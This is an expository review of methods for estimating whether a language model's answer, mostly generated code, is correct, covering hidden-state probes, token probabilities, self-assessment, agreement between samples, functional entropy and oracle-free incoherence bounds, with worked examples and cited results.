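# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct: hidden states, sampling, execution and text

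## The prediction task and how success is measured

Large language models write answers, and increasingly whole programs, that read well but are sometimes wrong. Correctness prediction means estimating whether a particular answer is right without an answer key. Researchers have built predictors from the text of the answer, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, agreement among repeated attempts, how programs behave when run, and the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Much of this work concerns code.

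Task 121 in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, is a typical case. The model must write a program that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) prints a model's attempt beside the benchmark's own solution. The attempt has a sensibly named running total, a correct check for oddness, and a loop that starts at position 1 and moves two places at a time. Python counts positions from 0, so the loop visits the odd positions instead of the even ones. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the right answer is 5 + 7 = 12, but the program returns 1. It runs without an error message, and it returns the right answer, 0, for any list made up only of even numbers.

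The model's own confidence does not identify the correct program in this pair. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) found that CodeLlama 7B was more likely to write the wrong program than the correct one. When asked to state its confidence in words, the model did not state higher confidence in the correct program either.

### The correctness label

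The correctness label is the yes-or-no fact that a predictor tries to recover. For code, a program is usually labeled correct if it passes every test that comes with the task. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) follow this convention in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. They run the tests only to produce labels for training and evaluating the predictor, which never sees the test results for the program it has to score. They also separate this label from a second one, which records whether a model's verdict on a program is correct. If a model rejects a wrong program, its verdict is correct but the program is not, so predicting whether to trust the verdict is a different task from predicting whether the program works.

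Much of this research uses code mainly because code can be tested. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, points out that no human has to judge the output. A test can check whether a program returns 12 for the list above, while deciding whether a paragraph of prose is true can require interpretation.

But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The faulty program for task 121 would pass if the tests used only lists of even numbers. To catch such errors, HumanEval+ adds about 764 test cases to each problem in the benchmark, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that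 had passed the original ones. In one task, a database password must be passed to another program as a string of characters. The original test tried only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. A language model generated the added tests, so some of the rejections may be mistakes, although Yu and colleagues reworked tests that demanded one particular implementation. In ordinary benchmarks too, tests written for one specific issue can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

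Length limits also distort labels, because a run that reaches the cap on output can stop before the model has given an answer. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) counts such a run as a failure if it contains no valid code. By that count, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 66.8% of its attempts at 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming tasks. It succeeded in 71.8% of the attempts that contained any code. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a bigger effect on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With a cap of 224 tokens (words or pieces of words), 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. The two percentages have different denominators, but most of the apparent errors at the lower cap had little to do with arithmetic.

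*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) explains that truncation is correlated with length, length with difficulty, and difficulty with wrong answers. A predictor trained on labels affected by truncation may therefore be partly predicting which answers will reach the length limit.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, the software chooses one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different programs, some right and some wrong. Campos and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem.

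The model computes each probability through a stack of layers, and Klassert (2026) gives the standard account of this process in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*. Each token starts out as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates that vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and its length is the same at every layer. The model in Di Cicco's study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a program of 200 tokens produces 7,200 hidden states, or more than 18 million numbers.

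Researchers usually pick one or a few layers, then either use the hidden state at the last token, which can contain information from all the text before it, or average the hidden states over the answer's tokens.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. Most probes for correctness are linear. Such a probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

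$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training examples with known labels, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An even simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of failing programs from the average hidden state of passing ones, then scores a new program by how far its hidden state extends in the direction of that difference.

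A successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness and that a weighted sum can extract. The model may not use this information, and the probe may be detecting something like program length rather than correctness itself. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues raise both concerns about their own method. One reason to prefer a linear probe is that it has less capacity than a large neural network to memorise its training labels.

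### Six kinds of evidence

Predictors differ in what they need from the model and its surroundings. The usual sources of evidence, roughly in order of the access they require, are:

1. The prompt. It exists before the model has written anything, and it may already show that a task is hard.
2. The text of the answer, which anyone who receives the answer has.
3. Token probabilities. The provider of the model has to release them along with the text.
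4. Several samples for the same prompt, which cost one full run of the model each.
5. Execution. This takes a safe environment in which to run the programs and some inputs to run them on.
6. Hidden states, which require the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever runs it.

The order is only rough because there is more than one kind of access. Extra samples and execution take computing time and engineering work but don't require access to the model's internals, so they remain possible when token probabilities are unavailable, which is common. *Code-MUE* (2026) motivates its execution-based method partly on the grounds that these systems typically restrict access to weights and hidden states, and often to the output scores behind the token probabilities.

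Surveys call the two ends of this range black-box and white-box, but they classify the middle differently. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) counts both token probabilities and hidden states as white-box access. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) puts methods that use token probabilities in a separate gray-box category. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "white-box" whether a method needs the model's weights, or from "black-box" how much computation it takes.

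### AUROC and calibration

Most predictors give each answer a score. The usual measure of the quality of these scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Suppose a predictor scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones at 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

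Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for AUROC when errors are rare. If 94% of answers are correct, a predictor that calls every answer correct is right 94% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5, because all its scores tie. AUROC is also hard to estimate precisely when the test data contain few incorrect answers. In one of Kirin's tests, with about 19 incorrect answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from adding hidden states ran from 0.004 to 0.290.

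AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example would leave it at 0.83, but the new scores would be badly misleading if read as probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the two common summary measures. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and success rate, taken over groups of answers with similar scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label, and it also rewards good ordering.

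### Across questions and within them

The same AUROC can mean very different things depending on which answers go into the pairs. Take an easy question with nine correct answers and one incorrect one, and a hard question with one correct answer and nine incorrect ones. Now take a predictor that ignores the answers altogether and gives a high score to everything written for the easy question and a low score to everything written for the hard one. Pooling the 20 answers gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs:

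| Correct answer comes from | Incorrect answer comes from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 81 | 81 |
| easy question | easy question | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| hard question | hard question | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| hard question | easy question | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC is 0.90. Comparing only answers to the same question leaves just the 18 tied pairs, which give an AUROC of 0.50.

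An across-question test pools answers to different questions, while a within-question test compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Kirin illustrates the across-question test with a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who is often right without watching the student. This teacher could not tell correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Real predictors also do worse within questions, but the gap is smaller. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors of program correctness on one programming language and tested them on another, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81 with all programs pooled, and between 0.58 and 0.64 within problems.

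The right test depends on the use. A predictor that recognises hard tasks can help a developer decide which tasks need careful review. Recognising hard tasks does not help when choosing the best of ten programs for one task, where only within-question performance matters. Any predictor that sees only the prompt scores exactly 0.50 on that measure, because it gives all ten programs the same rating.

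Within-question tests need several answers per question, so a study with one answer per task, such as Di Cicco's, cannot include one. They also discard every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kirin generated answers to 1,164 logic questions, but the main within-question test used only 73 pairs from 43 questions. Holding the question fixed rules out only its difficulty as an explanation for a predictor's success, because two answers to the same question can still differ in length or style, and a predictor can exploit those differences.

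### Splitting the data by question

A predictor has to be tested on data it did not see in training, and this is easy to get wrong when each question has several answers. Suppose an experimenter shuffles the 20 answers above and trains a probe on 16 of them. The four test answers then belong to questions that also appear in the training data. The probe can learn to recognise the wording of the easy question and give its remaining answers high scores because nearly all the training answers to it were correct, which is no help on a new question. This is leakage, meaning that information about the test data gets into training. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) lists answer formats and difficulty cues among the things that leak in this way even when the sampled texts differ. The remedy is to split the data by question, so that all answers to one question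 are in either the training set or the test set.

Sometimes grouping the data by question is not enough, because different questions can be about the same subject. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a dataset with several questions about each of a number of scientists. One kind of probe, a small neural network, reached an AUROC of 0.730 when all questions about a person stayed together and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. Another method's AUROC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917 on a Llama model. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where probes detect corrupted reasoning, results from grouped and ungrouped splits differed by at most 0.003 for all five models. Because the size of the effect is hard to predict, published results from random splits are difficult to interpret unless someone has rerun the experiments with grouped splits. Kirin did this for his own earlier work and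 found that leakage between related training and test items had inflated the results.

Test data can also leak through the choice of layer. A researcher who tries a probe on every layer and reports the best test score has used the test labels to choose the layer, and some of that score is luck. Di Cicco avoids this by choosing the layer on subsets of the training data and using the test data once, at the end. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the highest score over all layers without using a separate set of problems to choose the layer, so its figures are probably somewhat high. Results from Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their probes had to pick the correct program out of four candidates on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that call software libraries. The probes succeeded 56.7% of the time on average when the layer was chosen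 on separate validation data, and 61.6% with the layer that scored best on the test data.

When a benchmark is split by question, the training and test questions still come from the same benchmark, whereas a predictor in real use will meet other kinds of tasks. Campos and colleagues therefore also train on LiveCodeBench and test on BigCodeBench, and vice versa. They also train predictors on one programming language and test them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. They use the same split of problems for all three languages, so that the training data can't include a Python solution to a problem whose Java solution is in the test data.

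## Token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement between samples

Some methods predict whether an answer is correct from the model's outputs alone, without running any code. They use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's own assessment of the answer, or a comparison of several answers to the same prompt.

### Token confidence

A model that writes an answer of $L$ tokens assigns a probability $p_j$ to the token at each position $j$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks with every token. At 0.99 per token, a program of 200 tokens has a probability of about 0.13 and a program of 400 tokens about 0.02. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, known as the length-normalised sequence probability:

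$$\text{LNSP} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}$$

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, also had a practical reason to normalise. Their programs averaged about 200 tokens, and the raw products of the token probabilities became too small for the computer to represent.

The trouble with an average is that one doubtful token hardly moves it. The faulty program for task 121 goes wrong in a single place, the position where the loop starts. Suppose a model gave the token there a probability of 0.30 and each of the other 199 tokens 0.99. The length-normalised probability would be 0.984, compared with 0.990 if every token had 0.99. The minimum token probability would be 0.30, because it keeps only the weakest token:

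$$\text{MTP} = \min_{j} p_j$$

Both formulas look only at the tokens the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives. Let $p_{j,1}, \dots, p_{j,K}$ be the probabilities of the $K$ most likely tokens at position $j$, rescaled so that they add up to 1. The entropy at that position is

$$H_j = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{j,k} \log p_{j,k}$$

The entropy of a next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ tokens are equally likely. Two tokens with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 have an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06 nats. Dividing entropy by $\log K$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, sometimes called negentropy. A predictor can average this score over the answer's tokens or use the lowest value.

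On code, the lowest token value predicts correctness better than the average. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues compared these measures in *Functional Entropy* (2026) on programs from five OpenAI and Google models. For Python programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.58, the minimum token probability 0.76 and the minimum negentropy 0.77. Minimum negentropy was the best token measure in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. This is probably because most tokens in a wrong program would also appear in a correct one, so the average mostly reflects tokens unrelated to the mistake.

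The same experiment shows that a well-calibrated score can still be poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the length-normalised probability had an expected calibration error of 0.015, the lowest of any method, despite its poor AUROC. The model solved 91% of the problems, so a score that stayed near 0.9 for every program would be well calibrated but would not help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On database queries, where the five models were right 21% to 45% of the time, the same measure had a calibration error between 0.42 and 0.71.

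Whole-answer probabilities did no better in other studies of code. Sharma and David found a correlation of at most 0.17 between an answer's probability and the share of tests it passed. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured the entropy of the model's distribution over whole token sequences. The correlation between this entropy and correctness should be negative, but it ranged from −0.43 to +0.27 across seven models. Neither study tried using the lowest token probability in an answer.

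### Asking the model about its own answer

A model can also assess an answer after writing it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled answers from models of up to 52 billion parameters, then showed each model a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score, called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the reply "True". The tasks ranged from trivia and arithmetic to HumanEval.

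P(True) distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, and did so better in larger models. But the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and the scores were well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples of the task. Showing a model several of its other samples before asking it to assess a particular one improved the assessment. Kadavath and colleagues also note that the models in this set-up had no way to distinguish their own text from text supplied by someone else. A different model could therefore read the same question and answer and produce a score by the same method.

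Stated confidence is simpler still, because it needs no access to token probabilities. When prompted, the model outputs a confidence rating as a number or a phrase. Bouchard and colleagues offered six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and mapped them onto a scale from 0 to 1.

P(True) and stated confidence both give uneven results on code. In that study, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.83 on Python. On SQL, it beat every other method for two of the five models, reaching 0.82 with GPT-4o. On Java, it fell to 0.53 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, little better than guessing. Stated confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models and languages, and no model did well in all three languages.

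*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares the methods on 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, each with four options. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.21 for stated confidence, 0.19 for P(True) and 0.31 for agreement among samples. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The model also gave a readable statement of confidence on only 39 of the 50 questions.

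### From self-consistency to semantic entropy

Agreement among samples became popular as a way to improve answers. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples many answers to one question and returns the most common. Developers then began to use the share of samples that agree with that answer as a measure of confidence. A large majority is evidence that the answer is right if the model usually reaches the right answer by several routes and makes different mistakes on different attempts.

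Counting matches is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. It fails for longer answers, because two sentences or two programs can be written differently and still be equivalent. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that different wordings of one correct answer also raise token entropy, although the answer is no less reliable. In a program, entropy rises in the same way when the model is equally likely to name a variable `total` or `result`.

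Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to the detection of false statements in 2024. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero, so that they can differ. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which follows the 2024 version, draws five.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one cluster. A natural-language-inference model, trained to say whether one passage implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It is Paris" would share a cluster, and "Lyon" would not.
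3. Work out the probability $P(C)$ of each cluster and take the entropy over clusters:

$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C) \log P(C)$$

The simplest estimate of $P(C)$ is the share of the samples that fall into the cluster. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task, of which seven behave in one way, two in another and one in a third. Then

$$SE = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

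The entropy is highest when all ten programs behave differently, at $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Dividing the entropy of 0.80 by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a normalised confidence of $1 - 0.80/2.30 \approx 0.65$. If all ten programs behaved alike, the entropy would be 0 and the confidence would be 1.

The calculation does not depend on which programs are correct, so the result would still be 0.65 if the seven were wrong and the two were right. Semantic entropy also gives a single score for the whole set, so it cannot rank the ten programs, and neither can a predictor that sees only the prompt. One can rank them by scoring each program on the share of the other nine that behave the same way. Each of the seven programs in the large cluster then scores 6/9, or 0.67, each of the two scores 1/9, and the last scores 0.

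The original method weights each cluster by the probabilities the model gave to its answers. A developer who receives only text from a provider doesn't have these probabilities, but for code, counting the samples in each cluster works almost as well. Sharma and David found that on easy LiveCodeBench problems, entropy had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed when they used length-normalised probabilities, and −0.51 when they counted every sample equally. Wei and colleagues found almost identical correlations with and without the weights for seven models. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the weighted version was never the best method for any model or language.

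### Functional entropy

For code, clustering is a much bigger problem than the weights. Two programs have the same meaning if they are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every valid input. Natural-language-inference models are trained on ordinary sentences, which doesn't prepare them to detect that a loop starts at 1 instead of 0.

Bouchard and colleagues measured the effect in May 2026 on 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 in Java translated from Mostly Basic Python Problems, and 270 in SQL. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.5, which OpenAI and Google have since superseded. For each problem, a model wrote one answer by always taking the most probable token, then ten more by sampling. The task was to predict whether the first answer was correct. Because each problem has only one labelled answer,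 every AUROC in the study comes from an across-question test.

Clustering by natural-language inference failed almost completely. On Python and SQL, it put all eleven programs in one cluster for more than 80% of the problems, whether or not the programs did the same thing. The entropy was then 0 and the confidence 1 for both correct and incorrect answers. AUROC was near 0.5 in nearly every case.

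The solution was to use a language model as judge instead of the inference model. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two programs at a time and judged whether they would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. The first program starts a cluster. Each later program joins the first cluster whose representative the judge considers equivalent to it, or starts a new cluster if none matches. Functional entropy is the entropy over these clusters divided by $\log 11$, the maximum for eleven programs. The functional equivalence rate is the share of the ten samples that the judge considers equivalent to the first answer.

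The ranges below give the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models.

| Predictor | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
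| Clusters by natural-language inference | 0.50–0.53, one model 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

Methods based on the judge were best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. On Python, they beat the best token measure by 0.06 to 0.09 for every model. Their scores were also fairly well calibrated without adjustment. On Python, functional entropy had an expected calibration error between 0.04 and 0.15.

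On Java, the advantage over the best token measure ranged from slightly below zero to 0.06. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's fixed boilerplate makes the samples more alike, leaving less disagreement to measure. The labels may also contribute. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the competition problems in Python but only 53% of the supposedly basic problems in Java, which would be odd if ordinary programming mistakes caused most of the failures. If a task description is vague and all eleven programs implement the same reading of it, they will agree with one another but fail tests written for a different reading.

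Similarity between sampled programs can partly predict correctness even without a judge of whether they behave the same way. CodeBLEU, a standard measure of how similar two programs are in wording, syntax and data flow, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on Python when averaged over the samples. On Java its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69, and it was the best method for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The judge makes two kinds of error, with opposite effects on the score. Wrongly merging programs that behave differently hides disagreement and makes the answer seem more reliable than it is, but this was rare. Bouchard and colleagues ran the Python programs on test inputs and found that 96% of the clusters with at least two members contained only programs with identical outputs. For SQL the figure was 93% to 97%, but they checked only whether the queries in a cluster all passed or all failed, and two queries can fail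 in different ways. Wrongly separating equivalent programs creates false disagreement. The judge separated about 10% of the Python programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% of those by GPT-4o mini from the main group of programs with the same outputs. For SQL the estimates were 42% and 45%. These are upper limits, because programs that agree on the test inputs may differ on others. Separating too much lowers the confidence scores of correct answers, but functional entropy still had an AUROC of 0.84 on GPT-4o mini's SQL queries, only 21% of which were correct.

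Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash-Lite changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, while replacing it with GPT-4o mini lowered the AUROC by up to 0.07.

Five samples work nearly as well as ten. In most settings the AUROC was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the value with ten, and the maximum number of judgments needed to form the clusters fell from 55 to 15. Generating the samples costs more than judging them. For a Python problem with GPT-4o, one answer cost about $0.004, ten extra samples $0.036, and the judgments between $0.002 and $0.010. Running the programs can replace the judge where a safe environment is available.

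### When every sample contains the same mistake

All measures of agreement fail when a model makes the same mistake in every sample, however well the samples are clustered. The samples agree, so the entropy is zero and the wrong answer gets the highest possible confidence.

In an example from Wei and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to count the steps needed to collect the numbers from 1 to k when going through a list from the end. It wrote three programs that handle the list differently but miscount the steps in the same way, so even a perfect judge would put them in one cluster.

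Such cases were common in the small models that Wei and colleagues tested. They sampled six programs for each easy problem in LiveCodeBench and grouped them by their outputs on the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the problems for which at least three of the six programs were wrong, 31% for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B had at least five programs with the same wrong behaviour.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the same failure in question answering. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's wrong first answer. They then tested how well several predictors separate correct answers from errors of this kind, and from errors on which the samples vary:

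| Predictor | AUROC, samples vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy loses its predictive value here largely by definition, because these are the errors on which all samples agree. The other two rows are more informative, because token probability and P(True) need only one answer and still got worse. When a model repeats a mistake every time, it tends to give that mistake a high probability and often fails to recognise it when asked. P(True) still kept some of its predictive value, while agreement had none.

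Widespread misconceptions are one source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular false beliefs, and reported an AUROC of 0.58. Average entropy was only slightly higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones (0.115 versus 0.060 nats) because the model had learned the false beliefs and repeated them consistently.

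Larger models don't necessarily make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew, errors on which the samples vary became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Ding's study drew 50 samples per question. In 77% of the GPQA results for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less on the same questions, but the model was no less accurate. In a smaller check on 48 questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20%. These percentages don't apply to programs, because some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions may come from a preference for certain option letters, which has no counterpart in code.

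Many current models reason at length before they answer, which also makes their errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning switched on and off but the weights unchanged. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made errors much rarer. Overall, agreement remained a good predictor of correctness, and its AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.06 lower with reasoning on.

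Turning on reasoning may reverse how token confidence relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the probability of the answer tokens was positive with reasoning off and negative with reasoning on, so higher confidence counted against the answer when the model reasoned. His explanation is that the chain of reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how firmly it was settled. The reversal appeared in only one of the two models, and the weight also depends on the other five signals. Still, a threshold chosen for a model with reasoning off may be wrong for the same model with reasoning on.

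A second model can help expose a mistake that one model repeats. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with at least five programs in one wrong cluster fell to 6%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because if all three programs from one model are correct, at most three of the six can be wrong. But mixing the models also made entropy a better predictor. Its correlation with the share of tests passed went from −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone to −0.74 for the pair. Adding gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B, a larger model from the same family, brought no improvement.

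A second model helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors. On GPQA, Ding found much more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as their general preferences for particular answer letters would predict. The answer key may be wrong for some of those questions.

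## Running the programs without a reference solution

Functional entropy relies on a language model to judge whether two programs do the same thing. Running both programs on the same input shows whether their outputs match for that input, but not which output is right. That requires an oracle, which is anything that supplies the right output, such as a trusted solution or a set of tests with known answers. Benchmarks include an oracle, but a developer who asks a model for a new program usually doesn't have one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Researchers have tried two substitutes: other programs that the model writes for the same task, and tests that a model writes.

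### Comparing the outputs of sampled programs

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compare sampled programs with one another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several programs from the same prompt, by default ten.
2. Generate inputs. The software starts from the few example inputs that come with each benchmark task and makes random changes that keep the type of the data. It may add 1 or 10 to a number, delete a character from a string or swap two elements of a list. By default it produces 1,000 inputs. Where a task has no example inputs, a language model can write some.
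3. For each input, pick two of the ten programs at random and run both, with a time limit of 60 seconds.
4. Compare the two outputs. The share of inputs on which they differ is the estimate of incoherence.

The theory behind this uses two probabilities. Let $\Pi$ be a program that the model samples for the task, $X$ a random input, and $f^*$ the function that a correct program computes. The pointwise error $E$ is the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. The incoherence $I$ is the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input:

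$$E = P\big(\Pi(X) \neq f^*(X)\big), \qquad I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big)$$

Incoherence can be at most twice the error. If both programs give the right output $f^*(X)$, their outputs are the same. So whenever the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and each program is wrong with probability $E$. Therefore

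$$I \leq E + E = 2E, \qquad \text{or} \qquad E \geq I/2$$

The right-hand side of the last inequality needs no oracle, which is what makes the bound useful.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for task 121, which is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and we run them on the list 5, 8, 7, 1. Seven return 12, two start the loop in the wrong place and return 1, and one ignores positions and returns 13. Two programs drawn with replacement give the same output with probability $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$. The incoherence on this input is therefore $1 - 0.54 = 0.46$, and the error must be at least half that, 0.23.

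The true error is 0.3, because 12 is the right answer. But the calculation would be the same if 12 were wrong. Then at least seven of the ten programs would be wrong, for an error of at least 0.7. In fact it would be 0.8 if the two programs were right, 0.9 if the single one was, and 1 if none were. The bound holds in every case, but it is only close to the truth when most of the programs are correct. (Independence allows a slightly tighter bound. Two correct programs always agree, so $I \leq 1 - (1-E)^2$, which raises the minimum error in the example from 0.23 to 0.27.)

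Like zero entropy, zero incoherence does not imply zero error. If all ten programs returned 1, the lower bound on the error would be 0.

Pointwise error also differs from the correctness label used elsewhere. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a pointwise error of 0.001, but a single failure makes it incorrect. Valentin and colleagues prove the same inequality for this stricter standard, where $E$ is the chance that a program is wrong on at least one input and $I$ is the chance that two programs differ on at least one input. Testing can't establish that two programs agree on every possible input, so the experiments measure the pointwise version.

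### How many faulty tasks incoherence detects

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on 426 tasks from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP). For each model, they looked at the tasks on which the sampled programs made at least one error. On average, incoherence was above zero on 69% of these tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The mean pointwise error was lower on tasks with zero incoherence than on all tasks. It fell from 0.11 to 0.05 on HumanEval and from 0.30 to 0.19 on MBPP, which is still considerable.

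More samples detect more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Programs per task | Faulty tasks detected, MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, HumanEval | Cost of generation, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

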